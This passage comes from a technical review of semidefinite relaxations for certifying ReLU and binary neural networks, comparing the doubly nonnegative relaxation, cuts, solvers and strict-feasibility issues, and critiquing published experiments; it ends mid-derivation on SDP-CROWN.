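Brown and colleagues derive the result for a bounded polytope of inputs, such as a box, from Burer's theorem on complementarity constraints. That theorem assumes that the linear constraints alone bound every variable in a complementarity constraint. Here they don't, because v and n can grow by the same amount without changing v − n. Brown and colleagues get bounds by propagating intervals, but those bounds depend on complementarity. Adding the upper limits on v and n as explicit constraints would fix this, but it isn't necessary, because Bai, Mitchell and Pang (2014), in *On QPCCs, QCQPs and Completely Positive Programs*, prove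 exactness without any boundedness assumption when the objective is linear.

Their version also replaces the nonnegative vectors with vectors from other convex cones, so it can handle a ball of inputs. Lifting ‖x − x̄‖² ≤ ε² directly would not be exact, because the lifted constraint limits only the average squared distance over the runs, and some runs could start outside the ball.

All of the computational hardness is now in the constraint that the matrix be completely positive. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues note. Mixed-integer programs are just as hard in the worst case, but the matrix constraint has the advantage of standard relaxations.

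### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. A matrix with these two properties is called doubly nonnegative. Replacing "completely positive" with "doubly nonnegative" gives an SDP with the same matrix and one extra linear inequality per entry.

As with copositive matrices and their approximation, the two kinds of matrix differ only from size 5 on. This difference is the only source of error in the relaxation. A sequence of tighter SDPs, due to Parrilo, closes in on the completely positive matrices. In the dual, level r of this hierarchy accepts a matrix M of multipliers if

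```
(Σ yᵢ²)ʳ · Σ Mᵢⱼ yᵢ² yⱼ²
```

is a sum of squares. Level 0 is the standard approximation of copositivity described earlier, and it is the dual form of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. According to Burer, the size of the description at level r grows roughly as nʳ for a matrix with n rows, so only small r are practical. Level 0 is the cheapest because it needs no variables beyond those already in P.

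After the relaxation, the squared equations require the Gram vector for g·y to have length |h| and component h along **e**, so it must equal h**e**. The equations between layers therefore hold for the vectors, not only for their first-row components. The inequalities are preserved less fully, because the vectors of two nonnegative quantities need only have a nonnegative inner product.

As written, the relaxation is never strictly feasible. Burer points out that for every equation

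```
(h, −g)ᵀ P (h, −g)  =  h² − 2h·h + h²  =  0,
```

so P always has a zero eigenvalue. Substituting v − z for n, and a − Ax for s, removes these equations along with the extra rows, and leaves the bound unchanged.

### Removing one group at a time

Brown and colleagues call the following constraints verification-defining:

- the linear input equations, with slack variables, and their squares
- the linear network equations and their squares
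- the complementarity constraints

They argue that dropping any one of these constraints would make even the exact program describe a different problem. The linear input equations matter even though they look the most dispensable, since their squares would remain. For example, the output of max(0, x − 0.8) on [−1, 1] is at most 0.2. Without the linear equations, only the mean square of x + s has to equal 1. An average that gives weight 0.39 to a run with x = 1.6 and the rest to a run with x = 0 satisfies this, and its output is about 0.31.

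Brown and colleagues tested how much the doubly nonnegative relaxation loosens when one group of constraints is removed at a time. They generated 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, drawing weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. For each removal, they minimised the output over the box [−1, 0.1]² and compared the results with exact minima from a mixed-integer solver. Removing the linear input equations loosened the bound least and sometimes left it exact. Without entrywise nonnegativity, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000, which matches the range of 10² to 10⁴ that Zhang and colleagues cite. Without the squared network equations, they ranged from 63 to 40,000. Brown and colleagues report in a figure caption that removing any group other than the linear input equations typically gives gaps of around 10².

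**With the constraints as printed, the largest of these errors should be infinite.** If entries of P may be negative, nothing limits the length of the input vectors, because the interval constraint on an input, (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0, only requires the product of its two slack variables to be nonnegative. The complementarity spheres then grow without limit. Dropping the squared network equations has a similar effect. For any M, one run can have v = M and n = 0 and another v = 0 and n = M, so that v − n averages zero while v averages M/2. The relaxation has no finite minimum unless all ten output weights are nonnegative, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. A solver can easily fail to detect this because the objective grows only as the square root of the matrix entries, so the finite errors probably reflect where the solver stopped.

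Without the linear network equations, the remaining constraints still limit each hidden output to 3 and the final output to 31 in absolute value, so a typical relative error of 100 is hard to explain unless the figures are percentages.

So the ablation shows that these groups of constraints can't be removed without a replacement, but the sizes of the errors don't rank the groups by importance. The error sizes also don't measure what entrywise nonnegativity would add to the basic SDP, whose interval constraint on each input already makes its bound finite.

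### What the earlier SDPs leave out

Substituting for n and s makes the doubly nonnegative relaxation easy to compare with the others, because they all use the same matrix. For a box of inputs, the differences are:

| Constraint | Basic SDP | DeepSDP | LayerSDP | Doubly nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network equations for Gram vectors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementarity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
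| Products of two input slacks | same input only | same input only | same input only | all |
| Products of v's and n's | none | certain sums, as slope constraints | none | all |
| Products of a v or n with an input slack | none | none | none | all |
| Triangle cuts | no | no | yes | implied in the first hidden layer |

The basic SDP and LayerSDP also have hidden-layer bounds. In the first hidden layer, the doubly nonnegative relaxation implies these as well, if the limits come from interval propagation. The upper limit u on a pre-activation is then reached by setting each input to one end of its interval, so u − z is a nonnegative combination of input slacks and v(u − z) ≥ 0 holds in the lifted matrix. Subtracting complementarity gives the hidden-layer bound:

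```
v(u − v)  =  v(u − z) − v(v − z)  ≥  0.
```

In the same way, n² ≤ |l|n. Let S = v/u + n/|l|. Because vn = 0, the two bounds together give S² ≤ S after lifting, so S ≤ 1, which is the triangle cut. For a network with one hidden layer, adding either constraint to the doubly nonnegative relaxation therefore can't change its value. This argument fails in deeper layers because u − z then involves slacks on hidden outputs, which the relaxation doesn't include. Brown and colleagues call these additions strengthening constraints. They also prove that multiplying pairs of inequalities already in the relaxation adds nothing if each inequality has a slack variable and a squared equation.

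Some of the omissions that Brown and colleagues attribute to the earlier methods are not in the originals. They list the squared network equations as missing from the basic SDP and DeepSDP, but in both methods z is only shorthand for a weighted sum of outputs, so the vector equations hold automatically. Their rewritten basic SDP treats n as a separate variable and is strictly weaker. For the pair z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ on [−1, 1]², it bounds v₁ + v₂ by 4, the same as interval arithmetic, while the original gives 2.41. Their rewritten DeepSDP also replaces each slope constraint with two separate product constraints, which are stronger in the lifted matrix.

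The paper also compares the methods on the same 100 networks. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude lower than the other methods'. DeepSDP and the basic SDP with triangle cuts were sometimes exact, but the basic SDP never was. It isn't clear which forms of the relaxations Brown and colleagues solved. The rewritten DeepSDP would have no finite bound on most of these networks, which suggests they used the original DeepSDP.

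The extra accuracy requires more inequalities, and every entry of P now appears in a constraint, including products of neurons in distant layers. The lossless split into layer blocks therefore no longer applies.

### Where the doubly nonnegative relaxation is still loose

The pair of neurons above also shows how much the extra products can achieve. In the basic SDP's solution, the lifted value of (v₁ − z₁)(1 + x₂) is about −0.29, so the doubly nonnegative relaxation excludes it and gives a lower bound than 2.41. Zhang and colleagues plot this example and find a strictly smaller feasible set. The bound still isn't exact, though. The Gram vectors

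```
x₁ = (0.85, 0.45, 0),      x₂ = (0, 0, 1),
v₁ = (1.05, 0.2, 0.8),     v₂ = (1.05, 0.2, −0.8)
```

satisfy every constraint, including all the products, and give v₁ + v₂ = 2.1. The true maximum is 2.

If we add neurons for −z₁ and −z₂, the products no longer help at all. In the basic SDP's solution, which gives 2.83 instead of the true 2, the input vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the four output vectors are

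```
(0.707, ±0.5, ±0.5)        with all four combinations of signs.
```

The inner product of any two of these vectors is 0, ½ or 1, and their inner products with 1 ± x₁ and 1 ± x₂ are 0.707 ± 0.5, so none is negative. Each neuron's vector n is the output vector of its negated partner, so these checks cover the n's too. The solution is therefore feasible for the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which also gives 2.83.

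This happens for every network of paired neurons without biases on a centred box, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for a ball. The worst-case ratio for these networks is therefore still Grothendieck's constant.

An exact relaxation can be hard to recognise from the solver's matrix, because the solution can have rank above one when there are several worst-case inputs. Brown and colleagues give a network whose output is −(|x₁| + |x₂|) on [−1, 1]², with a minimum of −2 at all four corners. The SDP returned −2.0002, and numerically factorising its matrix into four nonnegative vectors recovered one corner from each vector. Finding such a factorisation proves that the bound is exact, by the same argument as for the completely positive program.

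### (DNN)² and its rank-2 factorisation

Interior-point solvers quickly run out of memory on this relaxation. The (DNN)² method of Zhang and colleagues, from August 2026, uses the factorisation that already speeds up some solvers for the basic SDP. It writes P = RRᵀ, where R has only two columns, and optimises over R. This makes P positive semidefinite, so only the linear constraints on its entries remain. For the test network of Brown and colleagues, P has 31 rows: one for the constant, 26 for the split inputs, hidden neurons and output, and four for the slack variables. R therefore has 62 entries, compared with 496 distinct entries in P.

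The problem in R is nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a local optimum. In a maximisation, the value there can lie below the relaxation's optimum, and even below f*, so it isn't a valid bound until we prove that it is the global optimum. The proof uses multipliers to combine the objective and the constraints into a certificate matrix S, much like the matrix M in DeepSDP. If the multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions at R and S ⪰ 0, then RRᵀ is a global optimum of the SDP.

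For the basic SDP, the multipliers at a solution are normally unique, so solving a linear system gives S, and checking its eigenvalues answers the question. Uniqueness follows from the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), which requires the active constraints to have linearly independent gradients. The doubly nonnegative relaxation can't satisfy LICQ. At a real run of the test network, at least one part of each of the 13 split numbers is zero, so at least 325 entries of P are zero and their nonnegativity constraints are active. The gradients of 325 constraints can't be linearly independent in a space of 62 unknowns.

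Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to these constraints. The squared equations also cause it at every feasible point, because the gradient of a squared equation is a combination of the gradients of the linear equation and of P[1] = 1. But this part of the freedom is harmless, because it amounts to adding any multiple of (h, −g)(h, −g)ᵀ to S, and positive multiples never lower an eigenvalue.

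With many valid sets of multipliers, the set that the solver happens to return may give an S with a negative eigenvalue even at the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the whole family for the best one:

```
maximise    θ
subject to  S(μ) − θI ⪰ 0
            S(μ)R = 0
            μ has the right signs, and is zero for inactive inequalities
```

The vector μ contains the multipliers, and θ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. In practice, the two optimality conditions, S(μ)R = 0 and zero multipliers for inactive inequalities, are relaxed by about the solver's error, because in finite precision there may be no multipliers that satisfy them exactly. An optimum with θ ≥ 0 certifies the solution.

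A negative optimum is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that the solution is not globally optimal, provided that the relaxation satisfies a constraint qualification such as Slater's condition (strict feasibility). That condition fails when the squared equations are written out, for the reason Burer gives. A negative optimum is therefore conclusive only after substituting for the redundant variables, or if another constraint qualification holds.

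### Results on small random networks

On 100 random networks of the size that Brown and colleagues used, (DNN)² found the relaxation's global optimum in 95% of cases, and the search certified each optimum it found. Zhang and colleagues then varied either the width of a single hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers, drawing 100 networks per configuration. The success rate was between 84% and 100%. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, whereas the basic SDP became looser as the networks grew. In 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the exact value but the certificate solver timed out.

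In the remaining failures, the search stopped at local optima, but it never wrongly certified them. For the basic SDP, a standard remedy is to add a column to R and search again. Zhang and colleagues have not yet developed an equivalent for the doubly nonnegative relaxation, so their method currently gives no bound in those cases.

These rates may not carry over to the networks people want to verify, because all of the test networks have two inputs and untrained weights. With two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the lines where pre-activations change sign divide the plane into at most 56 regions, and an exact method can check each one. The four-neuron example above also has two inputs, and its bound is 41% too high. Small changes to its output weights leave most of that gap in place, so exactness depends on the weights and not just on size. Trained weights are distributed differently from uniform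 random draws, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question of larger, trained networks open.

We also can't learn much about difficulty from their timing test, which uses networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1, and a single point as the input set. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons), while the time for the factorised problem grew much more slowly. Those times don't include the certificate search, which Zhang and colleagues solve as an SDP of the same dimension as the relaxation. The search can stop as soon as it finds any multipliers with S ⪰ 0, but until someone builds a faster version, a certified bound from (DNN)² takes about as much computation as solving the relaxation directly.

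## Experiments that add or remove constraints

Extra constraints make an SDP slower to solve, so they are worth including only if they tighten the bound enough on trained networks. Several groups have measured this by changing the constraints and re-solving the same verification problems. Some of these comparisons also changed the neuron limits or the test settings, so they don't fully isolate the effect of the constraints.

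Most experiments use the same classifiers of handwritten digits. MLP-Adv is the four-layer network on which Raghunathan and colleagues certified 82% of images against pixel changes of up to 0.1. The 6×100, 9×100 and 6×200 networks have five, eight and five hidden layers, with 100, 100 and 200 neurons per layer, and the usual pixel changes are 0.026, 0.026 and 0.015. The score is the percentage of the first 100 test images that a method certifies. The solver is MOSEK, a commercial interior-point code.

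### Triangle cuts

Batten and colleagues first tested LayerSDP, which adds triangle cuts to the basic SDP, on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using the same method to compute neuron bounds throughout. For pixel changes of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the basic SDP certified fewer images than the triangle LP, so the looseness of the one-neuron SDP also matters in trained networks. LayerSDP can't do worse than the LP, because the first row of its matrix satisfies all the LP's constraints. It outperformed both the LP and the basic SDP across the range of pixel changes.

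The cuts' contribution is harder to measure on deeper networks. On 6×100, LayerSDP certified 75% of images, while the basic SDP certified 52% of the same images in a later comparison by Lan and colleagues. But the two methods may have used different neuron limits. LayerSDP used symbolic propagation, which carries linear expressions in the inputs through the layers and gives narrower limits than interval arithmetic. The basic SDP may have used interval arithmetic, since its running times on 6×100 and three other networks match, to the second, those from interval-arithmetic runs that Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio published a year earlier in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. With interval arithmetic, LayerSDP certified 60%. If the 52% also comes from interval arithmetic, the cuts added 8 percentage points and the narrower limits another 15.

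Batten and colleagues also ran the faster variant of LayerSDP, which requires the outputs shared by neighbouring layer blocks to match, but not the products of those outputs. The share of certified images fell from 75% to 24% on 6×100 and from 92% to 33% on 6×200, close to the LP's 21% and 30%. Nearly all of the SDP's advantage over the LP on these networks therefore depends on requiring the products to match as well.

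### Products of neuron limits

The 2022 method of Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio adds products of interval limits to LayerSDP. Suppose that s is an input or output in one layer, with limits l and u, and y is an output in the next layer, with limits 0 and h. The SDP then also requires

```
y(s − l) ≥ 0,     y(u − s) ≥ 0,     (h − y)(s − l) ≥ 0
```

in lifted form. These are three of the four McCormick bounds on the product sy.

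Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each would need 30,000 such cuts. To save time, the method sorts each neuron's incoming weights by size and adds cuts for the largest first. If the bound is still inconclusive, it adds more cuts and solves again. On random networks with two inputs and four to ten hidden layers of 15 neurons, the first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement. The cuts helped more in deeper networks.

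On the 6×100 network, using at most 20% of the cuts raised the share of certified images from 60% to 82% with interval arithmetic, and from 75% to 90% with symbolic limits. Solver time per image rose from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds. On the 9×100 network the gains were larger, from 22% to 56% and from 35% to 70%. Lan and colleagues give the pixel change for this network as 0.015, while Batten and colleagues used 0.026. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the comparison between 35% and 70% is unfair, because the 35% comes from Batten and colleagues' paper. The abstract's most striking figure, a rise from 0% to 82% on a much larger network, is a comparison with the LP, not with LayerSDP.

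Lan and colleagues also considered the product constraint (vᵢ − zᵢ)(vⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0, but left it out on the grounds that positive semidefiniteness already implies it. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, had proved this for i = j and concluded that product cuts would only add computation time. When i = j the product is a square, so the SDP does imply the constraint. For two different neurons it doesn't. In the running example, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs in [−1, 1], LayerSDP bounds v₁ + v₂ by 2.41. Its only optimal solution has the Gram vectors

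```
x₁ = (1, 0),   x₂ = (0, 1),   v₁ = (1.207, 0.5),   v₂ = (1.207, −0.5),
```

and the lifted value of (v₁ − z₁)(v₂ − z₂) is −0.207. **The omitted constraint would therefore tighten this bound, whereas all the cuts that Lan and colleagues derived leave it at 2.41.** The doubly nonnegative relaxation already includes it, and LayerSDP could too, since it fits inside a layer block.

### Cuts that push the matrix towards rank 1

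If P has rank 1, every linear combination t of the variables satisfies P[t²] = P[t]². Positive semidefiniteness guarantees only that P[t²] is at least P[t]². The opposite inequality is nonconvex, but when t lies in [l, u] it implies the linear inequality

```
P[t²] ≤ (l + u)P[t] − lu.
```

The secant cut extends the basic SDP's interval constraint from single inputs to a combination of variables. It is called a secant cut because its right-hand side is the line that meets the parabola t² at both ends of the interval.

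Ma and Sojoudi first solve the basic SDP, then choose t from the eigenvectors of the matrix with entries P[ab] − P[a]P[b], which is zero when P has rank 1. As printed, the algorithm reverses the sign of this matrix, which would leave it no eigenvectors to choose from. It solves two more SDPs to find the range of t. It then divides this range into pieces, each with its own secant, and uses a linear program to find a single inequality that holds on every piece but excludes the current solution. Finally, it adds this inequality and solves the SDP again, for up to ten rounds.

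On small classifiers of iris flowers with five hidden layers, the basic SDP certified every input. With ten layers it certified none, and the sequential cuts raised this to 80%. With 15 layers, the cuts certified 60% of inputs when each range was divided at five points and 100% when it was divided at 20. Each percentage may rest on only five inputs, since all are multiples of 20 and the accompanying plots show five inputs per network. A ten-layer run took about two and a half minutes, more than half of it spent on the linear programs.

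Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), choose t from the weights before solving anything. The quadratic form in a neuron's complementarity constraint has one negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvector gives, up to scale,

```
t = w·s + (√(1 + ‖w‖²) − 1) v,
```

where w contains the neuron's weights and s the previous layer's outputs. If P[t²] = P[t]² for every neuron's t, the first row of P describes a real run and the bound is exact. Their method, BaBSDP, adds the secant cut for each t. If the bound is still inconclusive, it picks the t with the largest violation, halves its range and solves a separate SDP for each half.

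Before any branching, these eigenvector cuts add nothing to an SDP that already has all the product cuts within a layer block. When the limits of t are computed from those of the individual variables, (t − l)(u − t) expands into a sum of products of the variables' bound constraints with nonnegative weights, so the product cuts already imply that it is nonnegative. The advantage of the eigenvector cuts is that each neuron needs only one.

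IterSDP, the other 2023 method, adds one nonlinear constraint per layer block, built from sums over always-active neurons. In the last block the sum also includes the objective, and the constraint requires the resulting Gram vector to point along **e**. The vector's length is the unknown margin γ, so the constraint is nonconvex. The algorithm starts from LayerSDP's lower bound δ on the margin and minimises the squared distance between this vector and δ**e**, plus penalties for violating the constraints in the other blocks. A solution that satisfies all the nonlinear constraints has no penalties and a vector γ**e**, so if the minimum is d², γ must be at least δ + d. The algorithm raises δ by d and repeats. Taking the square root of the minimum magnifies small errors, so if the true minimum is zero, a solver error of 10⁻⁶ moves the bound by 10⁻³.

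The table shows the percentage of images certified. Apart from the first row, where the neuron limits are uncertain, the methods used symbolic limits.

| Constraints | MLP-Adv | 6×100 | 9×100 | 6×200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SDP | 82 | 52 | 22 | 76 |
| LayerSDP | 91 | 75 | 35 | 92 |
| LayerSDP with product cuts | 94 | 90 | 70 | – |
| IterSDP | 92 | 83 | 47 | 94 |
| BaBSDP | 92 | 80 | 47 | 93 |
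| Upper limit from an attack | 94 | 91 | 86 | 96 |

The product cuts did best on all three networks where they were tested. Lan and colleagues note that IterSDP could include them too, but give no results for the combination. BaBSDP's results don't separate the effect of its cuts from that of branching. On 9×100, IterSDP and BaBSDP also have the same running time, 625 seconds per image. IterSDP's figure looks like a copying error, because LayerSDP alone took 446 seconds, and an average of 2.8 further iterations at 167 seconds each would bring the total to about 914. IterSDP's 47% may be a copying error too.

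Later work, such as the 2026 SDP of Boyer and colleagues, has used the triangle and product cuts more than the sequential cuts, which require the full matrix.

### Tautologies in binary networks

A binary neural network has weights of −1, 0 or 1 and replaces the ReLU with the sign function, so each hidden neuron outputs y = 1 or y = −1. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, write y = sign(z) as y² = 1 and yz ≥ 0, then apply the same kind of first-order SDP relaxation. They prove that for every such network with at least two hidden layers, some linear objective makes this SDP looser than the LP.

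Their remedy has two parts. They split yz ≥ 0 into (y + 1)z ≥ 0 and (y − 1)z ≥ 0, and they add two redundant constraints, which they call tautologies. If z = w·x + b and n is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the tautologies are

```
(1 + y)(n − w·x) ≥ 0,     (1 − y)(n + w·x) ≥ 0.
```

They hold whatever sign y has, because no entry of x exceeds 1 in absolute value. Adding the first tautology to (y − 1)z ≥ 0 cancels the product of y and w·x and leaves

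```
(n + b)(1 + y) ≥ 2z,
```

which is one of the LP's two constraints for the neuron. The other pair gives the other constraint in the same way. The new SDP is therefore at least as tight as the LP for every linear objective.

A one-neuron example shows how much each change tightens the bound. Let y = sign(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and maximise x₁ + x₂ − y. The true maximum is 1. The original SDP gives a bound of √5, or about 2.24. Splitting the sign constraint lowers the bound to 1.5, and adding the tautologies lowers it to 1.

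Yang and colleagues tested digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, on 100 images. On the sparser network, with changes of up to half a grey level out of 255, the LP certified 31 images and the new SDP certified 60. With changes of up to one grey level, the LP certified 1 and the SDP 21. An exact solver with a ten-minute limit certified 94 images at half a grey level and 50 at one. On the denser network, with changes of up to half a grey level, the LP certified none and the SDP 23. These results compare the new SDP with the LP, so they don't measure how much the tautologies improved the original SDP.

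### Strict feasibility in deep networks

A tighter relaxation helps little if the solver can't find its optimum. Ueda and colleagues found that the basic SDP becomes unsolvable in practice at about ten layers, even for quite small networks, and attributed this to a loss of strict feasibility.

They measured the margin of strict feasibility, which is the largest λ for which some feasible matrix, with the inequality slacks included, has all eigenvalues at least λ. The problem is strictly feasible exactly when this margin is positive. For digit networks with 20 neurons per layer and images reduced to 5×5 pixels, they solved 50 problems at each depth in 512-bit arithmetic. The average margin fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten or more layers, the averages were slightly negative and the solver finished at most 18% of the problems.

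They identify two causes. One is inactive neurons, whose upper limit of zero forces a zero onto the diagonal of P. The other is small weights. Complementarity makes **v** no longer than **z**, which is a weighted sum of **e** and the previous layer's vectors. For a neuron in layer k + 1 with weights w and bias b, this gives

```
smallest eigenvalue of P  ≤  (1 + Tₖ)(b² + ‖w‖²),
```

where Tₖ is an upper bound on the total squared length of the Gram vectors in layer k. It starts at T₀ = (‖x̄‖ + ε√n)² for n inputs. Each later value is 1 plus the previous one, multiplied by the sum of the squares of the layer's weights and biases. A single neuron with very small weights and bias can therefore bring the smallest eigenvalue close to zero.

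Neither cause explains why depth matters. The experiments had already removed every neuron with a computed upper limit of zero. An undetected inactive neuron has a positive limit u, and the constraint V ≤ uv doesn't force V to zero. The eigenvalue bound usually weakens with depth, because Tₖ grows whenever a layer's squared weights and biases add up to more than 1.

Without hidden-layer bounds, the basic SDP is strictly feasible at any depth, provided that the input box has positive width and every neuron has at least one nonzero weight. One can build a strictly feasible point layer by layer, starting with linearly independent Gram vectors for the constant and the inputs that satisfy the input constraints strictly. Each **z** then lies off the line through **e**, so the top of its complementarity sphere satisfies v > 0 and v > z. Moving **v** slightly off the top into a new dimension keeps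 it on the sphere and makes it independent of all the earlier vectors. Because the vectors are independent, the resulting matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

With hidden-layer bounds, mixing a little of this matrix into the average of many real runs gives a strictly feasible matrix, as long as each neuron's output lies strictly between its limits for some input. The margin can still be tiny, because the bounds limit the squared length of the part of **v** perpendicular to **e** to (u − l)²/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of P can't exceed this. For example, a neuron with limits 0 and 0.001 caps the margin at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

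The measurements are consistent with a margin that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A feasible problem can't have a negative margin, so the negative averages are numerical errors of up to about 10⁻⁹. Up to eight layers, the margin fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two added layers. At that rate, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with ten layers, too small to distinguish from zero. Ueda and colleagues also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier work and concluded that all four lack strict feasibility. But two of the four margins, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, are larger than the average margin of their own two-layer networks, which they count as strictly feasible.

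### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the basic SDP:

- allowing complementarity to be violated by up to 0.01
- replacing v ≥ 0 with v ≥ 0.01z and weakening complementarity to an inequality, which they call LeakySDP
- rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix by the neurons' upper limits
- rescaling each layer's weights so that its smallest row has length 1
- removing the hidden-layer bounds

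(The weight rescaling, as printed, doesn't adjust later biases for the scaling of earlier layers, so it preserves the network's output only if those biases are zero.)

The test used full-size digit images and 20 neurons per layer, with 50 problems at each depth. The solver was SDPA, an open-source interior-point code, in ordinary precision. A problem counted as solved if the gap between the primal and dual values fell below 10⁻⁶. Up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the problems. Beyond that, the percentages were:

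| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SDP | 98 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerSDP | 82 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 24 |
| LeakySDP | 82 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Either rescaling | 88 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| No hidden-layer bounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 |

Always-active neurons may explain why LayerSDP did worse than the basic SDP. For such a neuron, v ≥ z and the triangle cut v ≤ z together force v = z, so the problem isn't strictly feasible unless the two inequalities are written as a single equation.

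The solver's success without hidden-layer bounds is harder to explain by the margin alone. In the main test, removing these bounds took the solver from solving none of the 12-layer problems to solving all of them. But on the 5×5 problems, removing them raised the average margin at eight layers only from 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and at 12 layers the margin was again indistinguishable from zero. The bounds may therefore also hinder the solver in another way, for instance by adding an inequality for every hidden neuron.

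### Do hidden-layer bounds bring any benefit?

Ueda and colleagues go further and argue that hidden-layer bounds bring no benefit and were carried over from LP methods without good reason. Their evidence is that removing the bounds caused no major loss in optimal value relative to LayerSDP. But they averaged the loss only over problems that every method solved. LayerSDP solved 2% of the problems at ten layers and none at 12 or 16, so the average comes almost entirely from networks with two to eight layers. They also don't give the size of the pixel changes, and if the changes were small, most relaxations would have been close to exact anyway.

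Other results, however, suggest that the bounds matter. A single neuron on [−5, 1] loses 12.5% without its bound, and the certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues were vacuous without hidden-layer bounds. In the experiments of Lan and colleagues, replacing interval arithmetic with symbolic limits raised LayerSDP's share of certified images on MLP-Adv from 80% to 91%. This is only indirect evidence, because the limits also determine the triangle cuts and which neurons can be deleted.

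The loss can also grow with depth, which an average over shallower networks would miss. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and pass it through several ReLUs in series, v₁ = max(0, x), v₂ = max(0, v₁) and so on. Only the first ReLU changes anything. If v is the final output, the largest value of v − ½x is therefore ½ at any depth. (As before, always-active neurons can carry x to the last layer.) The SDP bounds are:

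| ReLUs in series | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No hidden-layer bounds | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.884 | 0.992 |
| With hidden-layer bounds | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.685 | 0.717 |
| With triangle cuts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two ReLUs and no bounds, the optimal vectors are **x** = (−0.707, 0.707), **v**₁ = (0, 0.707) and **v**₂ = (0.354, 0.354). The first ReLU's output is 0, but its vector has length 0.707, which lets the second output rise above 0. The hidden-layer bound ‖**v**₁‖² ≤ v₁ rules this out. Without such bounds, the error grows from 0.207 with two ReLUs to 0.492 with eight.

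The bounds tighten the relaxation, but in deep networks they can stop the solver from finding its optimum. Ueda and colleagues count only solved problems, but even a failed run may yield a valid dual bound, so their success rates don't measure how many images each version could certify.

A further experiment would be to remove the hidden-layer bounds and also weaken complementarity to an inequality. LeakySDP used the inequality but kept the bounds, while the version without bounds kept the equality. The proofs about complementarity show that once the bounds are gone, the weakening doesn't change the optimal value. It does give the solver a larger feasible set, so the combination might solve more than 66% of the 16-layer problems. Triangle cuts could then recover some of the accuracy lost with the bounds. They involve only the first row of P, so they don't affect the proof that the weakening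 is lossless. For always-active neurons, the solver would need the cut as the equation v = z.

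## Tests on larger networks

Most of the trained networks in the experiments so far have at most about a thousand hidden neurons. Interior-point solvers already struggle at that size, either because the matrix is too big or because the problem gets closer to losing strict feasibility as depth increases. Many image classifiers have tens of thousands of neurons, and for those the alternatives to the SDP include verifiers that compute a looser bound in seconds.

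### Solvers for the full SDP

Two earlier solvers avoid interior-point methods. Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, work on the dual side and drop the condition M ⪰ 0. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of M is −θ, with θ ≥ 0. Then wᵀMw ≥ −θ‖w‖², and the neuron limits give an upper bound R on ‖w‖² for every real run, so

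```
c·vᴸ  ≤  d + θR
```

for any multipliers with the right signs. Gradient steps then lower the right-hand side. Finding θ requires only products of M with vectors, which take about as much computation as forward and backward passes through the network, and the memory needed grows linearly with the number of neurons. On two networks that nobody had trained for verification, with box inputs, certified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% for handwritten digits and from 6% to 40% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. (Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.)

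Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight certification of adversarially trained neural networks via nonconvex low-rank semidefinite relaxations*, instead factorise the lifted matrix as P = RRᵀ, where R has few columns, as (DNN)² later did for the doubly nonnegative relaxation. Their method's running time still grows with the cube of the number of pre-activations. According to *SDP-CROWN*, a 2025 paper that Chiu and Zhang co-wrote, neither solver is practical above about 10,000 neurons.

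### One inequality per layer

The fast verifiers mostly use linear bound propagation. They start from the objective and go backwards through the network, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box or ball has a simple formula. α-CROWN, a widely used version, also tunes the slopes of the lower lines with gradient steps.

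These lines come from an interval for each neuron, so the method treats the possible pre-activations of a layer as a box. If the input set is a ball, this is loose because the corners of the box are far outside the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and recomputes only the constant term, using an SDP that includes the ball constraint.

Suppose that a layer's pre-activations z are within distance ρ of a centre ẑ. For given slopes g, we want a constant h such that c·v ≤ g·z + h. Since ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖² is nonnegative, adding a positive multiple of it can only raise the left-hand side of what we need to bound:

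```
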